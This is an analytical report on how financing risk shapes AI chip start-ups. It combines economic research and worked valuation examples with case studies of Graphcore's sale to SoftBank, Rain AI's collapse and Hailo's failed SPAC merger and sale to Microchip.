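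In *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, Chen (2025) tried to measure those expectations directly. Chen used a language model to score newspaper articles for signs that a company might struggle to raise money, then trained smaller models on the scores and applied them to 4.1 million articles about American start-ups. Among companies that had raised money in the previous six quarters, a 10-percentage-point rise in the estimated chance of funding trouble reduced patents by 8% and slowed employment growth by about 20%. It also raised the chance of failing in any one quarter by 0.55 percentage points, an increase nearly three times the usual failure rate. A new round lowered the estimated risk, but it returned to its old level within two quarters.

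To separate cause from effect, Chen used changes in uncertainty about things like oil prices, exchange rates and government policy. This is the weakest part of the study, because that uncertainty can also make customers postpone purchases, which would hurt a start-up even if its funding were guaranteed. Chen controls for whether the economy is getting better or worse, but that may not remove the problem.

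Chen also found larger effects among late-stage companies, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expected early-stage companies to be the most exposed. If Chen is right, an AI chip company is most vulnerable around when it needs its largest rounds.

*Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) fits a model to the funding histories of American start-ups that raised their first round between 2005 and 2015. In the model, about 40% of these start-ups shut down even though continuing was worthwhile, and half of those would have reached a sale or a listing with continued funding. Long projects are affected most because they need more rounds.

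I would not take the 40% literally, because Parry's main estimate treats all start-ups as identical at the beginning, and investors who turned a company down may have seen weaknesses that the model leaves out. Conversely, Parry finds that at any given time, 12% of the start-ups that still have cash from their last round should already have closed.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that start-ups that raised their first money in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that went public were worth more and had more patents. Investors seem to back riskier and more original companies when money is plentiful, and some of these companies will need their next round after the market has cooled.

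### Bargaining when few investors can write the cheque

The examples so far assume that investors compete until they just break even. That assumption is more realistic for a $5 million round than for a $500 million one. Between 2014 and 2018, the 50 largest venture firms raised more than half of all venture capital, according to research by Lerner and Nanda that Janeway and colleagues cite.

Hellmann and Thiele (2018), in *May the Force be With You*, show how the size of a round and the number of investors affect its price, even before anyone has bargaining power. In their model,

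post-money valuation = R / (m + g × K / n)

where R is the company's expected payoff, K is the size of the round and n is the number of investors who share it. Each investor requires a return of m on the first dollar, and g is how fast the required return rises as it puts more into one company.

Needing more cash lowers a company's price, even if its expected payoff stays the same. Suppose the expected payoff is $1.4 billion and ten investors split a $200 million round equally. Each investor wants $1.20 back on the first dollar, and the return they require per dollar rises by one cent with each additional million they invest. At $20 million each, they need $1.40 back on the last dollar, so the post-money valuation is $1.4 billion divided by 1.40, or $1 billion. With only four investors, it is $824 million. If there are ten investors but the company needs $400 million for the same project,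 the post-money valuation is $875 million, and the pre-money valuation drops from $800 million to $475 million.

A powerful investor can push the price in either direction, depending on how much of the company it already owns and how much it puts into the round. Hellmann and Thiele give the example of an investor that owns 20% of a company raising $10 million at a post-money valuation of either $20 million or $25 million. If the investor puts in $2 million, it ends up with 20% at either valuation. If it puts in $3 million, it ends up with 25% at the low valuation and 24% at the high one, so it wants the low one. If it puts in $1 million, it ends up with 15% at the low valuation and 16% at the high one. An existing investor that takes a small part of a round therefore has a reason to support a high valuation, and Hellmann and Thiele warn against treating such valuations as a guide to final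 returns.

Outsiders know less about a company than its existing investors do, so they take it as bad news when those investors refuse to invest again, just as they do when the price is cut. *Informational Holdup by Venture Capital Syndicates* (Hong and Mella-Barral, 2024) argues that a refusal from more skilled investors does more damage, which lets those investors demand better terms. But a company can sometimes raise money after a refusal. In 19% of American rounds between 2010 and 2014 that had several investors and led to further funding, none of those investors ever invested again. The paper's evidence of this pressure comes only from companies' first two rounds. By the time a chip company raises its fourth round, outsiders may be able to test the chip themselves.

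Broughman and Fried (2012), in *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?*, studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 or 2004 and found little evidence that existing investors exploit founders. Existing investors mostly funded a round alone when no outsider would join, and they paid high prices relative to what the company later sold for. The sample is small and leaves out companies that went public or shut down.

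Outsiders still have good reason to be wary. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) found that rounds without a new investor were followed by more failures, fewer stock market listings and lower returns.

A short runway makes all of this worse. Once the chip project's prototype has worked, the second stage would create a gain of $1.3 billion. Suppose that only one investor can supply the $150 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf model company sales with Nash bargaining, a standard rule in which the two sides split equally whatever they gain compared with having no deal. The same rule can apply to this funding round.

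If the company has a year of cash, it could look for another investor, and its shareholders might expect to end up with $1 billion by doing so. That leaves $300 million to split. The investor gets shares worth $300 million for its $150 million, or about 21% of the company, and the pre-money valuation is $575 million. If the company has two months of cash and no alternative, the two sides split the whole $1.3 billion. The investor gets shares worth $800 million, or 55%, and the pre-money valuation is $122 million. Real investors may not demand this much, since founders with little left to gain may leave.

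### What changes a valuation between rounds

The same example shows what changes a valuation between rounds. If investors compete and funding is reliable, the company is worth $1.3 billion before its second round. The table shows how that value changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Cause | Change in the example | Pre-money valuation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
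| Technical results | Chance of passing the second stage falls from 50% to 40% | $1.01bn | Late or repeated tape-outs and failed customer tests, while competitors keep their valuations |
| Expected demand | Final payoff falls from $4bn to $3bn | $900m | Cancelled or smaller orders, also at other companies with the same customers |
| Comparable share prices | Final payoff falls from $4bn to $3bn | $900m | A similar fall in listed chip companies' shares, while orders hold up |
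| Investor appetite | Third round is available only 70% of the time | $865m | Fewer rounds closing in unrelated industries too |
| Remaining runway | The only available investor takes half the gain | $122m | Bridge loans or layoffs before the round, while similar companies with more cash keep their valuations |

Changes in demand and in the share prices of comparable companies can have the same effect on a valuation because both change the final payoff. Investors often estimate what a private company will be worth by multiplying its expected revenue by the price-to-revenue ratio of similar listed companies. A company that expects $400 million of revenue is worth $4 billion at a ratio of 10 and $3 billion at 7.5. It would also be worth $3 billion if the ratio stayed at 10 but expected revenue fell to $300 million. Investors can tell which happened from order books and share prices, but not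 from the valuation alone. Chahine and Daher, in *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, found that start-ups also look at how much their most successful peers have raised and learn to negotiate larger rounds.

Investor appetite probably affects valuations less than people in the industry tend to assume. Janeway and colleagues cite a study by Gompers and Lerner of more than 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995, which found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 20%. On that evidence, a drop in appetite would not normally halve a company's valuation. But the estimate covers only companies that raised money. If Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are right, the main effect of a bad market is that some companies cannot raise a round, so they have no new valuation to measure.

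They also expect the few companies that raise money in a bad market to raise more relative to their spending, so that they can wait longer before raising again. They cite anecdotes from 2009, when some investors would invest only if the company raised enough to last several years. Financing risk would therefore explain a market with fewer but unusually large rounds better than a general fall in demand for chips would.

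Several causes often combine. A respin uses up cash, and a company short of cash loses engineers, which delays the chip further. The order of events is the most useful evidence of which problem came first. If a company was on schedule when it started cutting staff, it probably ran short of money first. A missed tape-out followed by a failed round suggests that the trouble began with the chip.

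## Graphcore: from a multibillion-dollar valuation to a sale to SoftBank

The order of events at Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, England, is unusually easy to follow because British companies must file public accounts, and several of its investors were London-listed funds that regularly publish what they think their holdings are worth. Investors valued Graphcore at $2.77 billion in its last funding round, in December 2020. In July 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it for a reported $500 million to $600 million, less than investors had put in.

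### Six rounds in four years

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in 2016 to build a processor purely for AI. Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics chips, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Graphcore* explained the venture firm's 2017 investment by arguing that a chip designed for machine learning from the start could do much better. Graphcore's chip, the intelligence processing unit (IPU), had more than 1,000 small cores with memory right beside them, so data did not have to travel far. Microsoft became the first customer in 2018, according to *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (Toon, 2026). Microsoft also bought shares that December.

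| Date | Round | Amount | Lead or main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Series A | $30m | Robert Bosch Venture Capital (lead) | Not published |
| July 2017 | Series B | $30m | Atomico (lead) | Not published |
| November 2017 | Series C | $50m | Sequoia Capital (lead) | Not published |
| December 2018 | Series D | $200m | Microsoft, BMW, Samsung and Dell among others | $1.7bn |
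| February 2020 | Series D extension | $150m | Baillie Gifford, Mayfair and M&G among others | $1.95bn |
| December 2020 | Series E | $222m | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan (lead) | $2.77bn |

These rounds total $682 million. The larger ones followed technical progress, as expected when investors fund a company in stages. Graphcore had shipped its first chip by the time of the $200 million round, and it announced its second, made on TSMC's 7nm process, five months before the Series E.

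Graphcore's revenue was $10 million in 2019 and lower in the years that followed, according to XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* (2024). The Series E valued the company at 277 times its 2019 revenue. The new investors bought only 8% of the company, and in Gornall and Strebulaev's model, a headline valuation is less reliable when the round is small.

### The 2022 accounts

Graphcore's revenue fell 46% in 2022, to $2.7 million, and its pre-tax loss grew 11%, to $204.6 million, or about $76 for every dollar of sales. The company had already cut its staff by about a fifth, to 494, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea.

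Directors of a British company have to consider whether it can pay its bills for at least the next year. If there is serious doubt, they disclose a "material uncertainty" about its future as a going concern, and the auditor has to draw readers' attention to it. Graphcore's accounts, filed in October 2023, contained such a warning, which would apply if the company did not raise new money by May 2024, according to DCD's *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive*. Graphcore was talking to potential investors but had no agreement. It still expected to secure funding "before it is required", as UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023) quotes from the accounts.

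Graphcore had $157 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023). If it had kept spending cash at the rate of its losses, about $17 million a month, it would have run out after nine months, around when its accounts were published. The May 2024 deadline implies lower spending, about $9.5 million a month. The difference probably comes partly from the job cuts and partly from non-cash costs such as share-based pay and depreciation.

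Later accounts suggest that Graphcore spent even less than that. Endole's *Graphcore Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, implies that it had about £54 million (roughly $69 million) in the bank at the end of 2023. Its reserves had therefore shrunk by about $7 million a month over the year, and at that rate the rest would have lasted until the autumn of 2024. This estimate is rough because the 2022 figure includes short-term investments and the 2023 figure may not, but it suggests that Graphcore had only a few months of cash left when SoftBank bought it in July.

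### Why customers did not buy

Graphcore explained in its accounts that a weak economy had reduced demand for hardware. It also reported lower sales to "key strategic customers" and acknowledged that it depended on only a few of them. In 2024 Toon instead blamed a lack of capital. Graphcore had grown to about 500 people and was competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on the same problem.

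In 2023, Nvidia's sales of AI chips were soaring while Graphcore's revenue was still only about $4 million, so a weak economy is a poor explanation for Graphcore's results. In 2022 the company had lost a Microsoft supply deal that press reports had valued at $1 billion, according to Sifted's *Graphcore investor cuts stake valuation by 45%* (2024). Former employees told Sifted that Graphcore had made poor commercial and technical decisions, and that the AI market had moved away from what its chip did well.

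The IPU's memory may be part of what they meant. The second IPU held 0.9 gigabytes on the chip, which was a lot for memory of that speed. But GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At the usual two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, so it would take about 390 IPUs to hold the whole model in on-chip memory. Five of Nvidia's largest GPUs at the end of 2020, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold it in the memory beside their processors. Graphcore's systems could also use memory outside the chip, but it was much slower, and speed was the main reason to buy an IPU.

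Software was another obstacle. Knowles, the chief technology officer, told DCD that Graphcore had made the IPU unlike a GPU because "the world doesn't need another Nvidia". Developers therefore had to spend time converting their models for unfamiliar hardware, and many chose not to. In response, Graphcore offered IPUs through a cloud service so that customers could try them without buying machines, but it then had to pay for the machines itself when it was running out of money.

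The job cuts then made the product harder to sell. Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore* reports that HyperAI, a Graphcore partner, could not get technical support and became an Nvidia partner instead. HyperAI's chief executive had believed in 2021 that Graphcore's technology could beat Nvidia's. This is one customer's account, but Graphcore warned in a filing that limited resources for supporting customers could damage its relations with them.

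Graphcore also missed out on two other possible sources of revenue. The British government wanted to use domestic hardware in a £900 million supercomputer it was planning in Bristol, but it had not chosen Graphcore, the country's only large AI chip designer, by the time the company filed its accounts. In November 2023 Graphcore said that it would stop selling in China because of American export controls. Those controls cannot explain much of its trouble, because the United States introduced the first broad ones in October 2022, when Graphcore's revenue had been falling for years and the Microsoft deal was already in difficulty.

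### How investors marked down their shares

Graphcore never had a down round, and its official share price stayed at the Series E level while its investors, one by one, lowered their own valuations of their shares.

Listed funds have to report their holdings at fair value, the price a holding would fetch in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Just after a funding round, the price of the round is usually the best estimate. As that price gets older, the fund looks at whether the company has met its plans, how much cash it has left and how the share prices of similar listed companies have changed. The fund then estimates what the whole company might be worth and how much of that would go to the class of shares it holds.

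Take a fund that paid $20 million for 2% of a company at a $1 billion valuation. Investors have put in $400 million altogether, their liquidation preferences rank equally, and the fund's part is 5% of the total. The company then loses its main customer, and the fund considers three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Fund receives | Contribution to fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company recovers and sells for $2bn | 20% | $40m (2% of the price) | $8m |
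| The company sells for $300m | 50% | $15m (5% of the price) | $7.5m |
| The company closes and leaves nothing | 30% | $0 | $0 |

The fund would value its shares at $15.5 million, or somewhat less after discounting for time and risk. The $15.5 million figure is a write-down of 22.5%, although the expected value of the whole company has fallen 45%, to $550 million. An employee with the same number of common shares would get nothing in a $300 million sale, so those shares would be worth $8 million, 60% less than at the round's price. A fund's write-down can therefore understate the company's loss in value, and understate its employees' losses even more.

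Molten Ventures, a listed London venture firm that had backed Graphcore since the Series A, invested £24 million in total. It valued the stake at £113.5 million in March 2022, £37.2 million in March 2023 and £20.6 million in March 2024. The first cut, of two thirds, came in the year when the Microsoft deal fell through and Graphcore started laying off staff. At its peak, the stake was worth almost five times what Molten had paid, and Molten's right to get its money back protected only a small part of that value. By 2024 the stake was worth less than Molten had invested, and nearly all of its remaining value probably came from that right.

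Other investors valued the company very differently. Sifted reported that Sequoia had written off its entire stake, Baillie Gifford had halved the value of its own, and Schroders had cut its valuation by only 25%. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the Schroders trust invested in late 2020, when shares were at their most expensive, and its money-back right covered the full Series E price. Earlier investors had paid less per share and were entitled to less back per share. Sequoia's valuation of zero is harder to defend, because it also held preferred shares and a sale was likely to bring in something.

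These write-downs can also affect whether a company raises more money. XPU.pub argues that Sequoia's decision discouraged other investors from funding Graphcore. That is plausible, but investors could also see in the public accounts that Graphcore's revenue was $2.7 million, which alone might have deterred them.

### Who was paid in the sale

The search for a buyer started soon after the warning in the accounts. On 5 December 2023 the listed fund Chrysalis told its shareholders about a "likely disposal" without naming the company, and later confirmed that it meant Graphcore. By February 2024 newspapers were reporting talks with large technology companies. SoftBank was already involved by then, since Toon dates its close partnership with Graphcore to 2023.

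SoftBank took control on 11 July 2024. Neither company published the price. An investor told Jon Peddie Research that it was around £400 million, or $517 million, while Bloomberg's sources said around $600 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Toon said reports of $500 million were inaccurate but gave no other figure. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) reported that the price was below the nearly $700 million that investors had put in, and that only holders of preferred shares would be paid.

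The listed funds disclosed what they received. Molten got $26 million, or 0.9 times what it had invested, and its *Exit and Investment Update* (2024) credited the "downside protection" of its preference shares. Chrysalis Investments' *Disposal and Liquidity Update* (2024) put its expected proceeds at £43.8 million, 25% more than its latest valuation of the stake, and also credited its place in the order of payment. According to Shares Magazine, the Schroders trust got back its original investment minus some expenses, 22% more than its latest valuation of the stake.

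These payouts make the lower price estimates less likely. If every investor recovered 90% of its cost, on a total of $682 million, SoftBank paid the preferred shareholders about $614 million, close to Bloomberg's figure. But some investors may have done worse than Molten. The Schroders trust, which invested in the last round, recovered a slightly larger share of its money than Molten, which invested in the first. Newer investors may have had the right to be paid before older ones, although changes in the exchange rate could explain part of the gap.

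Common shareholders received nothing. Toon confirmed to Sifted that this included employees with stock options or restricted stock units, which are shares that staff receive after working for a set time, and said that he would receive a payout himself. Jon Peddie Research reported that at least three senior executives would get cash and stay to run the company, and that employees who stayed would get new equity to retain them. Former employees lost all their equity. SoftBank needed the current engineers and had no commercial reason to pay those who had left, even if they had designed the chips.

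By contrast, the investors who bought at the $2.77 billion valuation lost mainly the return they could have earned elsewhere in those three and a half years, even though the company's price fell 80%.

### Graphcore under SoftBank

Graphcore's revenue rose to £70.8 million in the 15 months to March 2025, from about £3 million in 2023, while the number of staff fell to 342. SoftBank, which owned the company for more than half of that period, may well have been paying it for design work, since outside customers are unlikely to have started buying 20 times as many IPUs.

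Graphcore issued a single new share to SoftBank for $457 million in April 2026, according to a CNBC report relayed by Digital Today. The report cited a person familiar with both companies who expected more funding during the year. Multiplying the price of that share by the number of Graphcore's shares would give an absurd valuation, because SoftBank owns the whole company and gains nothing by negotiating a realistic price with itself. The payment is still large, equal to two thirds of what all the earlier investors provided in six rounds.

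Graphcore now has almost 1,000 employees, twice as many as in 2022. It has new development centres in Austin and Bengaluru, and plans to invest up to £1 billion in Bengaluru. Of its two founders, Knowles resigned as a director in August 2025, and Toon stepped down from the leadership in July 2026 and has co-founded a venture capital firm. Graphcore's main known project is Izanagi, a chip that combines its technology with processors from Ampere, another SoftBank company. Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* says that SoftBank planned to install the chip in 2026 in data centres for Stargate, its joint project with OpenAI and Oracle.

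### A shortage of investors or a failed product

Toon's explanation that Graphcore was a good company with too little capital has some support. *Europe's AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026) reports that Fractile, another British chip designer, raised $720 million in November 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. Fractile plans to deliver its first commercial chips in 2027, so it raised more in one round, before selling anything, than Graphcore did in all its years as an independent company. If Graphcore had reached the same stage in 2026, it could probably have raised far more.

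Graphcore's sales problems began before its money problems. Revenue fell after 2019, although the company raised $372 million in 2020 and could afford engineers and customer support. The Microsoft deal fell through in 2022, and the first big layoffs came that September, more than a year before Graphcore warned about cash in its accounts. If its only problem had been a lack of willing investors, it should have had customers waiting for chips that it could not afford to make. Instead, very few customers bought the finished product it had on sale, even during the largest rise in demand for AI chips in history.

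The shortage of money made the sales problem worse, as HyperAI's experience shows, and it may have kept Graphcore from correcting its mistakes. The company's main new product in 2022, the Bow IPU, used the same processor as the 2020 chip, with a second piece of silicon attached to supply power so that it could run faster. A new design with more memory would have required another expensive tape-out. An investor considering whether to pay for one in 2023 would have had to believe that the next IPU would sell when two generations had not. Investors would have had reason to doubt that even in a good funding market.

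SoftBank's purchase shows that Graphcore's engineers and their knowledge were worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a group that already owned the chip designer Arm and wanted to build its own AI hardware, though it does not settle whether the earlier doubt was correct. Chrysalis made a similar point when it sold. It conceded that its original investment case had not worked out, but argued that SoftBank had recognised the value of Graphcore's knowledge. SoftBank can also use Graphcore's chips in its own data centres, which gives Graphcore a large customer committed to its success, something it never found as an independent business.

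## Rain AI and Hailo: what happens when a round does not close

Graphcore's investors recovered most of their money because SoftBank paid hundreds of millions of dollars for the company. Two other chip designers found no such buyer when their cash ran low. Rain AI, in San Francisco, failed to raise $150 million in 2025 and had laid off nearly all its staff by the summer. Hailo, in Tel Aviv, was valued at $1.2 billion in 2024 and tried to go public in 2026 by merging with a shell company. The merger fell through, and an American chipmaker bought Hailo, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars.

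### Rain AI's money and its chip

Gordon Wilson, Juan Claudio Nino and Jack Kendall founded Rain in 2017 to build chips that compute inside or very close to their memory, which saves the energy that other chips use to move data. They intended the chips for drones, security cameras and wearable devices. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, led a $5 million seed round, according to Pulse 2.0's *Rain AI*.

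In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of Rain's chips, more than Rain ever raised from investors. But the letter was not binding and depended on a successful pilot (Palazzolo, 2026, *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*). OpenAI never bought any chips from Rain.

The letter still helped Rain raise money. In 2022 it raised $25 million at a pre-money valuation of $90 million, in a round led by the venture firm Prosperity7. In its disclosures to investors, Rain cited the letter and Altman's personal investment, and said it had enough money to operate through early 2025. Wired reported these details in an article republished by AIPressRoom, *OpenAI Committed to Buying $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup*.

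In late 2023 Rain told investors that it might ship its first chips in October 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. By the time it had raised another $8.1 million, it had delayed its first customer-ready chip to 2025. Its total funding was then a little over $40 million, less than the $50 million to $75 million that the start-ups cited by SemiAnalysis spent on a 7nm chip, though a small chip for cameras should cost less.

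Rain then sought $150 million in a Series B at a valuation of about $600 million. If that valuation included the new money, the pre-money valuation was $450 million, about four times the $115 million post-money valuation of 2022. By the logic of the three-stage example, a fourfold rise would make sense if Rain had just passed a test that three quarters of projects fail. Investors had become much keener on AI since 2022, which could justify part of the increase, but Rain still had no chip on the market.

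### How the Series B failed

In November 2024 Altman was introducing Rain to "all his investors", according to a source quoted in Inshorts' *Sam Altman seeks investors for chipmaking startup Rain AI*. By February 2025 Rain was having trouble raising money and had begun looking for a buyer for the company, its patents or its team. Although it had raised more money since 2022, it reached this point almost exactly when its 2022 budget was due to run out.

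AIM Research's *Rain AI's Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles* gives several reasons for the failure. Rain had struggled to get contracts or letters of intent, and its chief executive, Will Passo, had left for personal reasons. His replacement, Kendall, was at least the third person in the job. An anonymous source described the founders as good engineers but poor salesmen. None of the reports names a large investor that had agreed to lead the round.

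Altman's support may have mattered less than it seemed to. He had personally invested only a little over $1 million. OpenAI, the potential customer that knew Rain best, was still waiting for a successful pilot, so outsiders had reason to wait for one too.

Rain sought a $3 million bridge loan to keep operating while it looked for a buyer. Even if its spending between April 2022 and February 2025 had equaled everything it ever raised, it would have averaged about $1.2 million a month. At that rate, the loan would have covered two or three months. That might have been long enough to negotiate a sale, but the money would not have paid for a tape-out. The reports do not establish whether anyone made the loan.

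OpenAI was the most obvious buyer. Richard Ho, then its head of hardware, told Rain that he did not want its intellectual property but might want some of its people. Rain's executives were told to list every employee in a spreadsheet, rank them and describe their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI did not hire them as a group, and Rain laid off nearly everyone in June 2025. A few months later OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents after all, for an undisclosed price. Waiting had not hurt OpenAI, because Rain had no cash and almost no staff by then and was in a poor position to bargain.

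Most accounts of Rain's collapse are based on the New York Post's reporting. TelecomLive's *Chip startup Rain AI backed by Sam Altman up for sale* and Inshorts both summarise it, and AIM Research also draws on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Palazzolo's article in The Information is better evidence because she had her own sources. She confirms the fundraising trouble and the failed sale but does not mention the $150 million target, the $600 million valuation or the bridge loan, so those details still rest on the Post's unnamed sources.

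### Why a round can collapse instead of shrinking

A chip company seeking $150 million can end up with nothing, even though some investors would presumably have put in something. This is because it needs enough money to reach its next milestone, such as a working chip that customers can test. If the milestone costs $150 million and the company raises $90 million, it will run out of money with an unfinished chip, and the investors will probably lose the $90 million.

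Suppose six investors are each considering putting in $25 million, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. A software company that could manage with $100 million needs only four of them, and has a 90% chance of getting at least four. A chip company that needs the full $150 million must persuade all six, and has a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power) of doing so. If one large investor took half the round and three others split the rest, the chip company would need only four agreements, and its chance would rise to 41%.

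Investors can agree to pay only if the round reaches a set minimum. This keeps them from funding a chip the company can't afford to finish, but the company gets nothing if the round falls short. Investors also watch one another, so a round may fill quickly once a respected investor joins, or fail when one drops out.

Cutting the share price brings in more investors, but a company can only cut it so far. Suppose investors think Rain would be worth $600 million with $150 million of new money in the bank. The existing shares are then worth $450 million. If investors instead think it would be worth $300 million with the new money, the existing shares are worth $150 million, so halving the estimate reduces their value by two thirds. If the estimate falls to $150 million, the existing shares are worth nothing, and the company cannot close the round at any price.

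Rain was especially exposed to the risk of a round not closing because the $150 million it wanted was more than its 2022 post-money valuation. A company in that position can choose a cheaper milestone, such as testing a smaller chip, and raise only enough for that. But it has to change its plan before its cash runs out, and new investors may ask why it had wanted the larger amount.

### Hailo had products but little revenue

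Hailo designs "edge" chips, which run AI models inside devices such as cameras, cars and robots instead of in a data centre. Orr Danon and three other veterans of Israeli military technology units founded it in 2017. Hailo raised $136 million in 2021 at a valuation of about $1 billion, and another $120 million in April 2024 at $1.2 billion. It raised $344 million in total, according to Peddie (2026) in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*.

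Unlike Rain, Hailo had several generations of chips on sale. It had more than 100 customers, according to Microchip (2026), which later bought it. But Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) describes dozens of customers, mostly in East Asia and especially China, and reports that Hailo struggled to earn significant revenue. More than 10,000 developers used its technology, but 80% of them worked with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists.

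Globes' *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* (2026) cites people in the industry who said that Hailo's technology was excellent but that the market had developed more slowly than investors expected. Manufacturing had also become more expensive, because the boom in data centre chips pushed up prices at Taiwanese factories. The sources are anonymous, and anyone who worked for Hailo or invested in it would rather blame the market than the product. Still, low sales after several generations of finished chips point to weak demand at the prices Hailo needed, whether customers disliked the chips or were not ready for them.

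In January 2026 Hailo laid off about 10% of its staff and borrowed $9 million from Delek Automotive, an Israeli car importer that was one of its largest shareholders. Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* reports that its emergency loans from interested parties totaled $12 million. If Hailo had by then spent the $120 million it raised in April 2024, it was using almost $6 million a month, and $12 million would last about two months. It lasted longer than that, presumably because of sales, remaining cash and the job cuts.

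### What Delek's accounts reveal

Delek is listed in Tel Aviv, so its accounts show how it valued its 12.1% stake in Hailo, much as the accounts of listed funds did for Graphcore. According to CTech's *Cash-strapped AI chip startup Hailo sees valuation halved to under $500 million*, Delek valued the stake at NIS 412 million (Israeli shekels) at the end of 2024 and NIS 170 million ($55 million) a year later. It therefore recorded a loss of NIS 242 million (about $77 million) on Hailo for 2025.

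AI Productivity's *AI Chip Startup Hailo's Valuation Drops From $1.2B to Under $500M* gives the earlier value of a 12.1% stake in Hailo as $412 million, but that figure is in shekels. At about 3.1 shekels to the dollar, the rate CTech's conversions imply, NIS 412 million is $133 million, which values Hailo at $1.1 billion. If the stake had been worth $412 million, Hailo would have been worth $3.4 billion, nearly three times its highest valuation. The stake's fall to $55 million would also have been a loss of $357 million, not the $77 million the article reports.

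By the same method, the $55 million stake values Hailo at about $455 million at the end of 2025. Delek started with offers from several shell companies and subtracted about 26%, because a merger would take time and shareholders could not sell immediately afterwards. The offers must have averaged around $615 million. SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Hailo to go public via SPAC merger* (2026) and Globes both treat the lower figure as the valuation in the planned listing, but according to CTech it is Delek's estimate after the discount.

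Delek's loan to Hailo charged 1.5% interest a month, or nearly 20% a year with compounding. The rate could double to 3% a month, about 43% a year, if Hailo did not complete a sale, listing or similar deal within a year. These terms were expensive, but an outside lender might have refused to lend at all. Delek had a $55 million stake to protect. If the loan raised the chance of saving that stake by 17 percentage points, it was worth making even if Hailo never repaid it. Existing shareholders often make bridge loans for this reason, and they can lose more money on a failing company by doing so.

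### Merging with a listed shell company

The shell companies that made offers to Hailo are special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs. A SPAC has no business of its own. It lists on a stock exchange, sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and keeps the money in a trust while it looks for a private company to merge with. In the merger, the private company's owners receive shares in the SPAC, and their company becomes publicly listed.

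Merging with a SPAC can be quicker than an ordinary listing. The chief executive of Einride, a Swedish maker of driverless trucks, gave speed as a reason for choosing a SPAC, according to Bloomberg's *Driverless Truck Firm to Go Public in New York SPAC Deal* (2025). A SPAC can also appeal to a company that has failed to raise money privately. The SPAC's founders, known as sponsors, typically get a fifth of its shares for almost nothing, but those shares become worthless if the SPAC does not complete a merger before a deadline, often two years away. The sponsors therefore have a reason to accept a company that other investors have turned down.

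The cash from a SPAC merger is less certain than in a funding round, because the SPAC's public shareholders can ask for their money back before the merger. When the Israeli battery company StoreDot agreed to a merger at an $800 million pre-money valuation, the announced value of the combined business assumed that no public shareholder would withdraw their money, according to CTech.

For example, a SPAC might have 20 million public shares, with $200 million in its trust, and 5 million sponsor shares. It agrees to merge with a chip company valued at $450 million, and gives the company's owners 45 million shares. If all the public shareholders stay, the company gets $200 million before fees. If 90% of them take their money back, it gets $20 million, and the remaining public shareholders and the sponsors hold 7 million shares, which is $2.86 in cash per share. At that price the owners' 45 million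 shares are worth $129 million, less than a third of the agreed $450 million. Sponsors often give up some of their shares to reduce this dilution.

During the SPAC boom of 2021, the Israeli chipmaker Valens agreed to a merger at a valuation of $1.16 billion, up from $500 million in its last private round, according to Globes' *Valens agrees SPAC merger at $1.16b valuation*. Hailo was pursuing a SPAC merger from a weaker position, because it urgently needed cash and its valuation was well below its previous one.

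Hailo signed only a non-binding memorandum to merge with a SPAC, in March 2026 according to CTech or April according to Globes. On 8 June it announced that the merger had stalled and that it had no other merger plans. It laid off 110 people, about half of its remaining staff. Hailo has not publicly explained why the merger failed. A possible explanation is that the SPAC could guarantee little cash, while Hailo needed money within months.

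### The sale to Microchip

On the day of the layoffs, Delek announced that it would write off most of its investment, which it had valued at NIS 197 million at the end of March. That was NIS 27 million more than at the end of 2025, probably because of the $9 million loan, which is almost exactly the same amount, rather than a rise in the value of Hailo's shares. In August, CTech reported another Hailo-related write-off of $54 million, close to the $55 million at which Delek had valued its shares at the end of 2025. The two write-offs add up to $131 million, nearly the full value of the stake at the end of 2024.

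Microchip, an American company that makes chips for industrial equipment, cars and aircraft, agreed in July to buy Hailo and completed the purchase on 21 September. It did not publish the price and told its shareholders that the deal would not materially affect its results. Sources told Globes that Hailo was selling for tens of millions of dollars and that Hailo's shareholders expected to write off their investment.

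At such a low price, a liquidation preference gives investors little protection. If Microchip paid $50 million, repaying the $12 million of emergency loans with interest would leave about $37 million for investors who had put in $344 million, or 11 cents for each dollar. By comparison, Molten recovered 90% of its investment in Graphcore.

Investors were still funding chip companies. In the week of Peddie's article, the European chip designers Axelera and Euclyd each reported a round of more than $100 million. Axelera, unlike Hailo, had moved beyond edge chips to data centres, where demand was stronger. Microchip could wait for the edge market because its other products already made money. Some of its customers use the same part for 10 or 20 years, so slow adoption is less of a problem for it than for a start-up that must raise money every two years.

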